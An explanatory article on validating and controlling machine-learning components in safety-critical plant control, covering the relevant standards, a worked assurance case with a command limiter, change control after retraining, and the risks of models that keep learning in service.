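A 2025 National Academies report concluded that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. The statistical methods behind them give little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance across the whole operating domain. The report compares a 97 per cent score on an image recognition test with a common safety target of one error in a billion, a 30-million-fold difference in error rates. The comparison is rough because image tests count every wrong label, including harmless ones, while safety engineers count dangerous failures, usually per hour.

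The report describes knowledge as of the end of 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Whatever the score, its main recommendation is that engineers design the whole system to meet the target even if the learned component can't, by adding fault detection or sensors that fail in different ways.

The National Academies advise that the team that validates a model should be separate from the one that builds it, and should collect its own test data. They also warn that a detector of unfamiliar conditions relies on the training data having varied in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment. In a plant, such a detector might recognise a new feedstock as unfamiliar only if it differs from earlier feedstocks in a way that they differed from each other.

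The documents answer the owner's two questions as follows:

| Document | Force | May a learned model perform a safety function? | Must it be frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Voluntary standard | Discouraged above level 1 | Safety software needs reassessment after a change |
| TR 5469 | Information only | Depends on its class and use | No, but it warns that continual change undermines validation |
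| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Yes, with a convincing argument | No, but a retrained model needs new approval |
| Machinery Regulation | Law from January 2027 | Yes, with outside assessment of self-evolving systems | No, but learning must not create a hazard |
| AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Yes, with high-risk duties | No, if the provider planned the changes |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary advice | Not banned, but it may fail to meet safety standards | No; CISA advises regular updates and validation |

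### An assurance case for limited command

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence for the claim, and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, as a good example of the method. A candidate model's six-month run in shadow mode is only evidence, and the case has to make clear that it supports a claim about missed deadlines much better than a claim about safe control.

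A good safety case also records challenges. A reviewer can dispute the evidence, show that it doesn't support the claim, or show that the claim is too vague to test. People who already believe a system is safe tend to skip this step. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft was lost, killing 14 people. An inquiry found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

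The small plant can serve as an example. Suppose its live controller, u = -0.6x, keeps running, and the candidate may adjust each command by at most 0.2 in either direction. A simple program called a limiter enforces this band. Disturbances can add up to 0.2 to the error each cycle. The top claim is:

*For four weeks of staffed shifts, version 7 of the candidate can adjust the command by up to 0.2 without causing the error to pass 5.*

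The live controller halves a small error. The worst adjustment and the worst disturbance then add 0.2 each:

next error ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.2 + 0.2

An error that starts within 0.8 therefore stays within 0.8. Even at the safety limit of 5, where the actuator is saturated, the next error is at most 4.9. This holds for any adjustment the candidate proposes, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the shadow log. It does depend on several other claims:

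| Supporting claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted adjustment can push the error past 5 | The calculation above and a recent test of how the plant responds | Wear may have changed the plant |
| The limiter and live controller always run on time | Timing tests on the plant's own hardware, with the candidate under full load | The tests may not have included the heaviest load |
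| The candidate's adjustments are likely to help | The shadow log and simulations with every plant model that fits it | The live controller produced every state in the log |
| The live controller can take back full command | Switching tests, including a crash of the candidate | A frozen sensor would mislead both controllers |
| The installed version is the tested one | Matching records of the model, software libraries and settings | A library update may change results without changing the model |

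The challenge about wear needs an answer before the trial. If the plant's growth factor had risen from 1.1 to 1.3, small errors would still stay within 1.34, but the worst adjustments could prevent recovery from any error above 2. The monitor could therefore withdraw the candidate whenever the error passes 1. An error that starts within 0.8 can't exceed 1 on the plant as modelled, so engineers would also learn from a withdrawal that one of their assumptions was wrong.

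A frozen sensor is more serious. If it keeps reading zero, the live controller does nothing, the candidate may increase the error by 0.2 per cycle, and a monitor that uses the same sensor detects no problem. The plant needs an interlock that uses a separate sensor. Without one, the case fails and the trial should not start. The owner should also ask why the live controller was running without that protection.

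The challenge to the shadow log is less urgent because it affects only the claim that the adjustments will help. The trial can test that claim safely, which is a good reason to run it.

Even after four successful weeks, the same argument works only for bands up to 0.3. With a band of 0.5, an error of 5 could grow to 5.2 in one cycle. Any band wider than 0.3 needs a different argument, for example one based on the state monitor described in the section on proofs.

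### What retraining invalidates

Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes a team may make, what it must retest and who has to agree. It applies to the plant as well as the model:

| Evidence | After retraining the model | After a change to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for the limiter, monitor or fallback | Still valid if it assumes nothing about the model | Needs recalculation |
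| Timing tests | Need repeating, though a network of the same size should pass | Usually still valid if the computers and their workload are the same |
| Inputs in the shadow log | Reusable for replay, unless the team trained on them | May no longer be typical |
| Outputs in the shadow log | Describe only the old version | Describe responses to the old conditions |
| Failure-free hours in command | Count for the old version only | Need a new argument that conditions are no more dangerous |
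| Operators' experience | May mislead them if the model behaves differently | Needs updating |

The third row is easy to get wrong because teams naturally want to train the next version on the latest shadow data, which then can't serve as an independent test. A team can keep some data independent by setting aside certain periods, including some of the rare events, before training begins.

The people who retrain the model shouldn't be the only ones who approve it. According to BSI, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 contains requirements for organisations that modify safety software. For an ordinary plant controller, the validation team could report the results, a process safety engineer could check which parts of the assurance case still hold, and the manager responsible for the plant could make the decision. Automatic updates from software suppliers complicate this, because they can replace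 a validated model overnight. CISA advises owners to obtain control over when AI features are on or off, and to require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can act inappropriately.

Some changes need less scrutiny than others. US nuclear plants can make some changes without asking the regulator first if their own evaluation shows that the change meets set criteria, one of which is that it causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. For a learned controller, correcting a label on a display is a minor change, but letting it control a second valve needs a new safety case.

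### Change plans for medical devices

Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release an update without a new submission. Other significant changes still need one.

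A plant could adopt a similar plan that allows, for example, monthly retraining with the same inputs, network size and command limits. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of simulated faults and two weeks in shadow mode. The plan would name the person who can stop a release, and would exclude new actuators or a wider band.

A plant controller affects its own future inputs, whereas a model that reads medical scans usually has no effect on the next patient's scan. Tests on stored data are therefore much weaker support for updating a controller, and a plant's plan needs closed-loop tests. Most industrial plants also have no equivalent of the FDA to examine the plan. An owner who writes, approves and applies it alone could set easy tests, so an outside assessor would add protection.

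The hotel system described earlier shows the danger of automating this step. Its second network can replace itself overnight under rules that are a kind of change plan, but no person has to review each version.

### Models that keep learning

The main objection to letting a model keep learning while it controls a plant is that its behaviour moves away from its tested behaviour. ISO/IEC warns that such continuous improvement undermines verification and validation. PIC/S is stricter and limits its draft rules for medicines manufacturing to static models, as explained in the first section.

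Learning in service can also make a model worse at handling emergencies. TR 5469 notes that repeated common observations can steer a model away from rarer behaviour that is just as real. Good controllers are particularly prone to this because most of their data come from near the set point. After a year without large disturbances, a controller might be better at correcting small errors but worse at correcting large ones, and its average accuracy score would probably have risen.

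One argument for continued learning is that the plant changes even when the model is frozen, so the evidence for a fixed model also goes out of date. The National Academies conclude that systems in open environments, where they will meet new situations, need an "outer loop" that detects these situations, collects data and retrains the model. CISA recommends continually refining models with new plant data, but also validating them in simulation before deployment. Both recommendations are compatible with deploying a series of frozen versions.

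Sudden damage is a stronger argument for learning during operation, because a damaged aircraft can't wait for engineers to retrain and approve a new model. Ladkin describes NASA flights in the early 2000s that used an adaptive neural network on a modified F-15. The network was meant to let the pilot keep normal control after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. However, these were experimental flights with a pilot on board, over a nearly uninhabited area. The argument is weaker for a chemical plant, which can often shut down when something fails.

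Much of the disagreement disappears if safety doesn't depend on the model. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, TR 5469's level D permits online updates because separation keeps the model from affecting the safety function. The limiter in the small plant offers similar protection at level C. Its calculation covers any adjustment of up to 0.2, even from a model that has just changed. But learning could still make the product worse or trigger the monitor more often.

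An owner can also keep the learning out of the live control loop. One copy of the model learns continually in shadow mode while a frozen copy controls the plant. At set intervals, engineers freeze the learning copy, test it and decide whether to promote it. The plant gets updates more slowly than it would from a controller that learns while operating, but every version that controls it has passed its tests. The learning copy still gets live data only from the states that the frozen copy produces, so it must also be trained on simulated emergencies or records of real ones.
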